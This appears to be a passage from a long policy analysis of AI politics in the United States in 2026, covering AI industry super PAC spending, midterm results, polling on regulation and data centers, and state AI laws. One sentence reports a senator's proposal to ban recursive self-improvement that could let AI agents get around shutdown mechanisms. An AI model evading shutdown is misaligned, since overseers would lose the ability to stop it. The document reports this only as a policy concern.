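Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Amodei personally gave another $1 million to the super PAC network. The condition may not have limited the network much. For example, a nonprofit with $10 million to spend on any purpose might split it between public education and elections. If another donor then gives it $20 million for public education, it can spend the whole $10 million on elections. Public First Action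 sent nearly $10 million in a single quarter to a super PAC that was active in a New York race (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Nonprofits of this kind usually do not have to name their donors, so voters could not tell who had paid.

Meta runs its own operation and concentrates on the states, which have written most of the AI laws. It has put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the aggregator Particle News. It has also funded super PACs in Texas and California and supports another together with Google, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

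Some groups pressure legislators between elections. In the week that Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation." The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who also helps lead Public First, called the draft's preemption clause a "generational mistake," Roll Call reported.

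The advertisements may have helped persuade Trahan to narrow the clause in July and drop it in November, but nobody outside her office can say how much they mattered compared with the other objections and her party's election victory.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest of the election was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million to support him, according to Fortune (2026), and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $6 million in federal lobbying in 2025.

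Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told the two companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a frontier law, which might deter other state legislators from writing one. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally in the House. Bores's supporters got even less for their money. They outspent his opponents by more than two to one and still lost. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

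It is hard to say whether the attacks cost Bores the seat. His supporters' advertisements may have offset them, and many voters had other reasons to choose Lasher. The race at least shows that a great deal of AI money was not enough to elect a candidate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was also running for the House, in San Francisco, but the two networks had their biggest fight over Bores.

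### Did the money change any results?

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won, two had not yet faced voters and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

A group can get a record like this by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose that of the 26 candidates whose races were over, 24 had a 98 percent chance of winning without help and the other two had an even chance. On average, between 24 and 25 of them would win even if the group's advertisements changed no votes.

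The cryptocurrency industry offers better evidence, because its main super PAC network, Fairshake, entered more races and was a model for the AI groups. The technology writer Molly White reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate mostly reflected how many safe races it had entered.

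The AI groups became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million, according to Stan. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The competitive races are the best place to look for an effect of AI money. The table, based on White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), shows those with AI money that had a result by the morning after the election. Among the groups listed, Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI organization, and Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC backed by technology workers who want stronger rules.

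| Race | AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Democrat |
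| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, a Republican | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, a Republican | Democrat |
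| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall, a Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in his primary | Republican |

Democrats won all eight races in which they had a candidate, regardless of which AI group had paid for advertisements. In Nebraska, Ricketts beat an independent. Public First succeeded in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and failed in Alabama, where it supported one. Party therefore explains these results much better than AI policy does. The money may have changed some margins, but it was too little to overcome a strong national swing.

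By the election, being known as the AI industry's candidate was a risk, and in South Carolina the industry's money may even have hurt Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1998.

Particle News reported that the super PACs' advertisements during the primaries were mostly about immigration, Trump and health care, not AI. A win for a candidate they backed is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI or preemption.

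The money could still influence Congress without changing any election result. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power comes from legislators' fear of them, and the same could be true of AI groups. A representative might drop an audit requirement to avoid $8 million in hostile advertising, and that influence would not appear in the election results. That fear has probably weakened since November, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has enough money left to pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

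### What voters told pollsters

Most Americans want more AI regulation. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to its *AI Topline* (2026), 65 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. Even among Republicans, who were less dissatisfied than Democrats, 53 percent said too little.

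Annenberg also asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were unsure. Supporters of preemption can cite this result, but the question did not mention blocking state laws. Someone who wanted a strong federal minimum and stricter rules in California could reasonably have chosen the federal government.

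Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became a larger election issue than frontier models. In a 2026 Emerson College Polling survey, 63 percent of voters opposed having data centers in or near their community, up from 42 percent in December 2025, and 27 percent supported it (*Opposition to data centers growing*).

Poll results on data centers depend partly on how the question is worded. A survey of 1,000 registered voters on May 5 and 6 by Napolitan News Service (2026) found 49 percent in favor of a new data center in their community and 40 percent opposed. The pollster had first told people that data centers power the internet connections used for remote work, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI, electricity bills or water. Wording can't explain the 21-point rise in Emerson's polls, because Emerson asked the same question each time. Opposition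 also rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in the year to 61 percent in one that summer, according to PBS.

By September, more than 75 percent of people in a CNN poll were worried about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Anger over data centers helped Democrats win, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). It may have decided some close races, particularly because Trump had tied his economic program to the industry. But the president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterms, so Democrats would probably have gained some without that anger.

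On the same day, voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. This is strong evidence that people dislike data centers, but much weaker evidence that they want licensed assessors or emergency orders, since a voter can object to a higher electricity bill without having a view on catastrophic risk.

### Schumer keeps the leadership

The Democratic victory led straight to a contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer on November 12 and made AI a central part of his campaign. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said at a news conference a week later. He wanted to make safeguards mandatory, hold companies liable for the harm their products cause, and change Senate procedures that let bills opposed by powerful companies sit for years (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

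John Hickenlooper tried to make both candidates compete on the subject. In a letter of November 19, he asked each for a "day-one plan" on AI, including support for independent evaluators and protection against cyber and biological risks. He argued that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election.

Van Hollen replied with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading developers and to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents get around shutdown mechanisms. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of experts that advised Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, Giella reported. Both men wanted legislation, but they differed more over how quickly the Senate should act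 and whether it could act under its existing rules.

Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader by secret ballot on December 1, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Van Hollen received 12 votes, twice the number of senators who had publicly committed to him.

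Senators voted on grounds other than AI policy. Some wanted a younger leader or better chances of promotion, and some were negotiating with Schumer over committee seats. Schumer's supporters pointed to the election victory and his experience of dealing with Trump. Still, the result makes it more likely that AI bills will go through the regular committees, whose incoming chairs he has been consulting.

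### A new AI committee, and new investigations

Several Democrats also want a new committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in late September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

The Senate can create a select committee, which Hickenlooper also wants, on its own, but Van Hollen's joint committee would need the House to agree. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the full Senate, while its Special Committee on Aging can only hold hearings and investigate. If a new AI committee couldn't send bills to the full Senate, a frontier bill would still have to pass through the Commerce Committee or another existing one. Giving the new committee that power would take some jurisdiction from the existing committees, so their chairs would have a reason to resist.

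A weaker committee could still hire technical staff, question developers in public and build knowledge that senators on a dozen other committees lack. Public hearings would also avoid the secrecy of Schumer's 2023 forums. But neither kind of committee would help Democrats find the Republican votes they need to end debate on a bill.

Democrats will gain subpoena power in both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They will not need Republican votes to investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and of the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. Several Republicans have also demanded answers about the government's part in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November.

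These investigations could complicate the frontier bills, because all three of the latest proposals would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Democrats may spend early 2027 accusing Lutnick of abusing his powers while asking Congress to give his department new ones.

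## How regional interests shape the proposals

Democrats will run both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but party is often a poor guide to where a politician stands on AI. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz are both conservative Republicans, yet in 2025 Blackburn led the Senate in removing Cruz's moratorium on state AI laws. One explanation is that politicians protect their home states' industries and voters. If those interests mattered more than party, politicians from the same state would usually agree across party lines, and each party would split according to its members' state interests. Both patterns occur, but mainly on a few subjects, such as music and data centers.

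### Tennessee's singers and the moratorium

A company can train software on a singer's recordings and sell new songs that imitate the singer's voice. Nashville's music industry has more to lose from this than most local industries. In March 2024, Tennessee's Republican governor, Bill Lee, signed the ELVIS Act at Robert's Western World, a Nashville music bar, according to Nashville Scene. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) explains that the act makes people liable for using AI to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. The act also lets a singer sue a company that supplies a tool designed mainly for that purpose.

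Blackburn worried that the moratorium would weaken protections such as Tennessee's Elvis Act. Cruz insisted in late June 2025 that his text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act." Blackburn and Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, nevertheless held a press conference on the moratorium with two Democrats from Washington State who opposed it, Senator Maria Cantwell and Attorney General Nick Brown. Tennessee's music industry helps explain the Tennesseans' concerns, but local business does not explain the Washington Democrats' opposition. Microsoft and Amazon are based in their state, and the companies' lobbyists were reportedly pushing for the moratorium.

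Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that she said would spare laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." But a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the text probably failed to protect laws such as the ELVIS Act. If a singer sued the maker of a voice-cloning program, the company could argue that redesigning the program was a disproportionate burden, and the singer would have to defeat that argument before the court considered the copied voice. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of the same loophole, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

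Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after striking it, the IAPP reported. She said the wording was "unacceptable" because it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act would, according to News From The States. TIME (2025) reported loud criticism of the deal, especially from child safety campaigners. Nashville's music industry explains why Blackburn wanted an exemption for artists, but it does not fully explain why she rejected a deal that contained one. The industry was still pleased with the moratorium's removal, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry welcomes removal of AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

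The same interest appears in the national AI bill that Blackburn drafted in March 2026. It would let people license digital copies of their voices, and let copyright holders seek subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work. But Roll Call reported that she took those provisions from bills by two Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Peter Welch of Vermont. Neither state has a music industry like Nashville's, so a senator can evidently support musicians without representing many of them.

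### California and the national rule

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and the state budget depends partly on their success. California taxes capital gains as ordinary income, so it collects more when technology employees and investors sell shares at a profit. In November 2025, the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office linked strong income tax receipts to stock market enthusiasm for AI. The Chamber of Progress appealed to this interest when it warned that bills like SB 53, California's frontier law, would drive investment and jobs elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

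The best evidence that local industry influences Democrats comes from the fight over SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren of San Jose and Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, had asked him to veto it, partly because they feared for the state's innovation economy. Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco opposed it too. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. These Democrats also objected for reasons unrelated to jobs, such as the immaturity of safety testing, so local interest was probably only part of their reasoning.

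A common California position is much harder to see in Congress. Republican Jay Obernolte led the July 2026 bill that would stop states from adding certain duties, while Democrat Sara Jacobs wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Democrat Adam Schiff would go further and require approval before release. These differences follow party more closely than geography, although Scott Peters, a San Diego Democrat, backed both preemption drafts that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

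Obernolte's district is mostly desert and mountain country east of Los Angeles, far from the AI companies. His interest in AI may come more from his background than from his district, since he studied the subject as a graduate student and founded a video game company. California's members seem unusually keen to help write the national rule, but they disagree on what it should require.

California also influences proposals through its opponents. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said in September 2025 that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country," Biometric Update reported. This could be a regional complaint about one large state governing the rest or a Republican complaint about a Democratic legislature, and the remark doesn't show which mattered more.

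### Texas, Utah and Florida

Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers in Texas, Utah and Florida. If party settled the matter, these states would have followed the White House and left AI to Congress. All three considered AI laws of their own, with different results:

| State and bill | Main terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas: Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) | Bans a short list of intentional misuses; lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules for 36 months | Signed June 22, 2025 |
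| Utah: SB 149 | Companies must disclose when people are dealing with generative AI | Became law in 2024 |
| Utah: HB 286 | Risk assessments, child protection plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Set aside in 2026 without a final vote |
| Florida: AI Bill of Rights | Parental consent before minors use companion chatbots; reminders that a chatbot is not human | Passed the Senate twice in 2026; the House refused to take it up |
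| Florida: SB 484 | Rules on data centers' electricity costs, water use and foreign ownership | In force since July 1, 2026 |

Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA and four other AI bills on the same day, according to Government Technology's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*. Cruz was then still trying to pass the moratorium in Washington. Texas Representative Chip Roy is a critic of preemption. These three conservative Republicans from one state took three different approaches. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, since a moratorium takes power from a governor but not from a Senate committee chair, but Roy and Cruz differ even though both serve in Congress.

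TRAIGA's requirements reflect Texas's wish to attract business. The version first introduced in 2024 was much more comprehensive, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) explains that the final act prohibits only a few intentional harms but gives the state broad powers to investigate. If a bank's software rejected more Black applicants than white ones without anyone at the bank intending it, that pattern alone would not prove a violation in Texas. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the bank to assess the risk of such discrimination in advance.

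White House opposition can stall an AI bill in a Republican legislature, as it did in Utah. HB 286, by Representative Doug Fiefia, would have protected whistleblowers and imposed civil penalties of up to $3 million, according to Deseret News (2026). The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long and gives no specific objection. The bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, Michael McKell, said the administration had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, KUER (2026) reported. The state House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and the speaker said he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

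Fifty Republican state legislators then wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was working on a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood.

The Utah result looks even more political when compared with the one in Illinois. Republicans there joined Democrats in giving SB 315 nearly unanimous support (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*), although it went further than Utah's bill by requiring audits. Illinois Democrats could have passed the bill alone, so Republicans who voted yes did not cause a defeat that the White House could otherwise have avoided. In Utah, Republicans could decide the outcome themselves, which gave the administration more reason to press them.

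In Florida, the fight was almost entirely among Republicans. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted the AI Bill of Rights, which included fines of up to $50,000 for companies that failed to fix violations. The Trump administration contacted House Speaker Daniel Perez to discourage it, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026). DeSantis argued in March that "big tech won't let Congress do anything," WPTV reported, but at the start of a special session in April, Perez said he expected Congress to act soon.

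But Perez's House had also been fighting DeSantis over other issues. It rejected his vaccine bill during the same special session, according to Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026). That feud may have mattered as much as the call from Washington. Campaign money is a weaker explanation. In March, a leading pro-AI super PAC gave $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the favorite to succeed DeSantis, but Donalds was in Congress and had no vote in the state legislature.

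Florida's Republicans could agree to regulate data centers but not chatbots. The data center bill, SB 484, passed the state Senate 31 to 6 and the state House 92 to 16, according to the FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. But Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) reported that the state House rewrote the bill after talks with the White House before passing it.

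### Colorado's argument within one party

Democrats control Colorado's legislature and governorship, and most of the struggle over the state's AI law was among Democrats. The 2024 law was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies would have had to assess their systems, tell regulators and consumers about them, and explain a decision to anyone who objected. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, but he, its sponsor and the attorney general promised almost immediately to change it.

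Polis had wanted a federal framework from the start, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). He said he worried that the law would hamper new technology. That put the Democratic governor fairly close to Trump's later position. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser, members of Colorado's delegation in Congress and the technology industry also wanted changes to the law, while unions and consumer groups defended its protections.

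In August 2025, Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session. Legislators introduced four competing bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it fell apart the next day, mainly over how far developers should be liable when their software discriminates. The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, blamed large technology companies and settled for delaying the law from February to June 2026.

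That delay passed 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate, and Democrats cast 15 of the 17 votes against it, according to the Colorado Sun (2025). Most Republicans voted with the Democrats who wanted more time. Because all these legislators represented Colorado, a general state interest cannot explain the split, which was between Democrats who worried more about business and those closer to the unions and consumer groups.

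Polis then set up a working group with members from technology, business, labor and law. Its plan became SB 189, which passed in May 2026 by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The bill requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them and to offer an appeal, but it drops the broader duties in the 2024 law. The state's technology association and a coalition of labor and consumer groups both praised the bill, and Rodriguez said "everybody lost and everybody won," the Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

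### Data centers change governors' minds

Data centers are much more likely than frontier models to make AI an issue in local elections. A data center uses local land, often local water, and a lot of electricity. A frontier model can harm people anywhere, so no town has a special reason to worry about it.

Virginia has had this argument longer than most states because the counties outside Washington, DC, hold the world's largest cluster of data centers. Loudoun County collects a lot of tax from them, but households elsewhere in Virginia may see only the effect on their electricity bills, because a utility that builds power lines and plants for new data centers can spread part of the cost over all its customers. The legislature's research agency estimated in December 2024 that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040,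 before inflation.

State regulators responded in November 2025 with new terms for Dominion's largest users. Starting in 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power line capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generating capacity, even if they use less. The same month, Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make data centers pay their fair share. Loudoun had already begun requiring the county board's approval for new data centers.

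Republican states have moved in the same direction. For about 15 years, state laws on data centers mostly gave them tax breaks, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). In the first half of 2026, states passed 28 data center laws, many of which increased state control over the centers. Oklahoma required electric companies to charge large users the cost of serving them, and Idaho limited where data centers could buy cooling water. Dozens of cities temporarily stopped data center construction. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, which the governor vetoed, and New York's sent one to Governor Kathy Hochul.

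Governor Greg Abbott's change of position in Texas is the clearest sign of local pressure. He had tried to make the state the center of the national data center buildout, but in June 2026 he asked for sweeping regulations on data centers in the 2027 legislative session (Sentendrey, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, called it a striking request from a Republican governor in a state proud of its friendliness to business.

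By early August, Texas Governor Abbott was halting approvals until regulators had audited every data center seeking to connect to the state's grid (Hallas, 2026, *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*). Critics said he should call legislators back to pass laws (KERA News, 2026, *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session*). Industry leaders praised the audit, which lacked key details, and policy experts doubted that it would slow growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). Abbott was running for reelection, so he had a reason to look tough on data centers without stopping them for long.

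In Florida, voters' anger influenced even Donalds, a candidate with Trump's endorsement and money from pro-AI groups. In July he announced a federal bill that would make data centers get all their electricity and water from private sources. He said the companies were "more than willing" to pay (Brown, 2026, *Florida GOP lawmaker and governor candidate says AI data center legislation keeps*). The bill could keep the cost of new power lines off household bills. It would do less to protect the water supply, because a private well can draw on the same groundwater as the town's.

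Byron Donalds's Democratic opponent for Florida governor, David Jolly, promised a pause on new data centers (Saunders, 2026, *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground*). After beating Jolly in November, Donalds repeated his own promise: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center." Within two weeks, residents of Auburndale, in central Florida, were urging their city commission to reject a data center (Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*). Donalds's donors evidently did not stop him from making the promise, but he has not yet had to act on it.

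Other national proposals also address the issue. Blackburn's draft would have the Energy Department make agreements with data center companies to protect other customers from higher prices, and the White House's March framework had a similar aim. The most drastic proposal, a national halt to new data centers, came from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Sanders represents Vermont, which has hardly any large data centers, so his wider campaign against the power of technology companies explains his bill better than local electricity prices do.

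### Party and region in the numbers

Individual cases can mislead, because it is easy to find a local interest that explains almost any politician's position after the fact. Counting laws is a better test. Babwah Brennen found that about 61 percent of states under full Republican control (14 of 23) had passed an AI law by July 1, 2026, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control (11 of 16).

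| | Republican control (23 states) | Democratic control (16 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI law, January to June 2026 | 14 (61 percent) | 11 (69 percent) |
| Law on companion chatbots or similar products, January to June 2026 | 8 (35 percent) | 6 (38 percent) |
| Frontier law passed by the legislature, as of July 1, 2026 | 0 | 3 (19 percent) |

The gap in the first row would have disappeared if two more Republican states had passed an AI law, and several legislatures were still in session. On chatbots, the parties differ more over the details than over whether to act, with Republican bills more often including strong age checks and parental oversight. Party matters far more for frontier laws, which only Democratic states have passed. Region explains that pattern poorly, because Illinois and New York have frontier laws despite being far from Silicon Valley, and Washington State, home to two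 of the largest AI companies, has none.

Babwah Brennen also compared the states' shares of federal broadband money, which Trump had threatened to withhold over "onerous" AI laws. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million at stake, compared with $742 million for states with one. But the first group included California, which had not yet passed an AI law that year and was widely expected to. Moving California to the second group would reverse the comparison, to $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for those with one. There is no sign here that states with the most money at stake held back from passing AI laws.

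Party looks more important than region in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study of 385 AI bills by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026). One combination of conditions shared by states with many bills was a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, and another was high income and a Democratic governor. States with Republican-leaning electorates tended to produce few bills. On bills that protect individuals, the low-activity group covered nearly the whole South except Virginia, which leans Democratic. If a regional attitude to AI mattered more than party in the South, Virginia should have looked more like its neighbors.

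The study counts introduced bills, many of which had no chance of passing, and the gap between the parties is small among enacted laws. It also doesn't measure local industries such as music or data centers, so it can't show whether they matter within each party. Utah, a Republican state, was the first to regulate generative AI, which makes it a clear exception to the study's general pattern.

Votes in Congress are even weaker evidence of regional influence. On the moratorium, 99 of 100 senators voted the same way, so neither party nor region can explain the result. The House had passed the moratorium by a single vote, but as part of a large tax and spending bill that members judged mostly on other grounds. A separate vote on preemption would be much more informative, especially if it showed whether Republicans from states with their own AI laws voted differently from other Republicans.

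National polls are also too small to compare states. Annenberg's 2026 survey had 1,330 respondents. Tennessee has about 2 percent of the country's population, so a sample that size would include roughly 28 Tennesseans, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. In Utah, Fiefia claimed in a press release for HB 286 that 90 percent of voters supported the bill, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. As the bill's sponsor, he had an incentive to publish a favorable poll, but if the figure was even roughly right, Utah's legislators sided with the White House over their voters.
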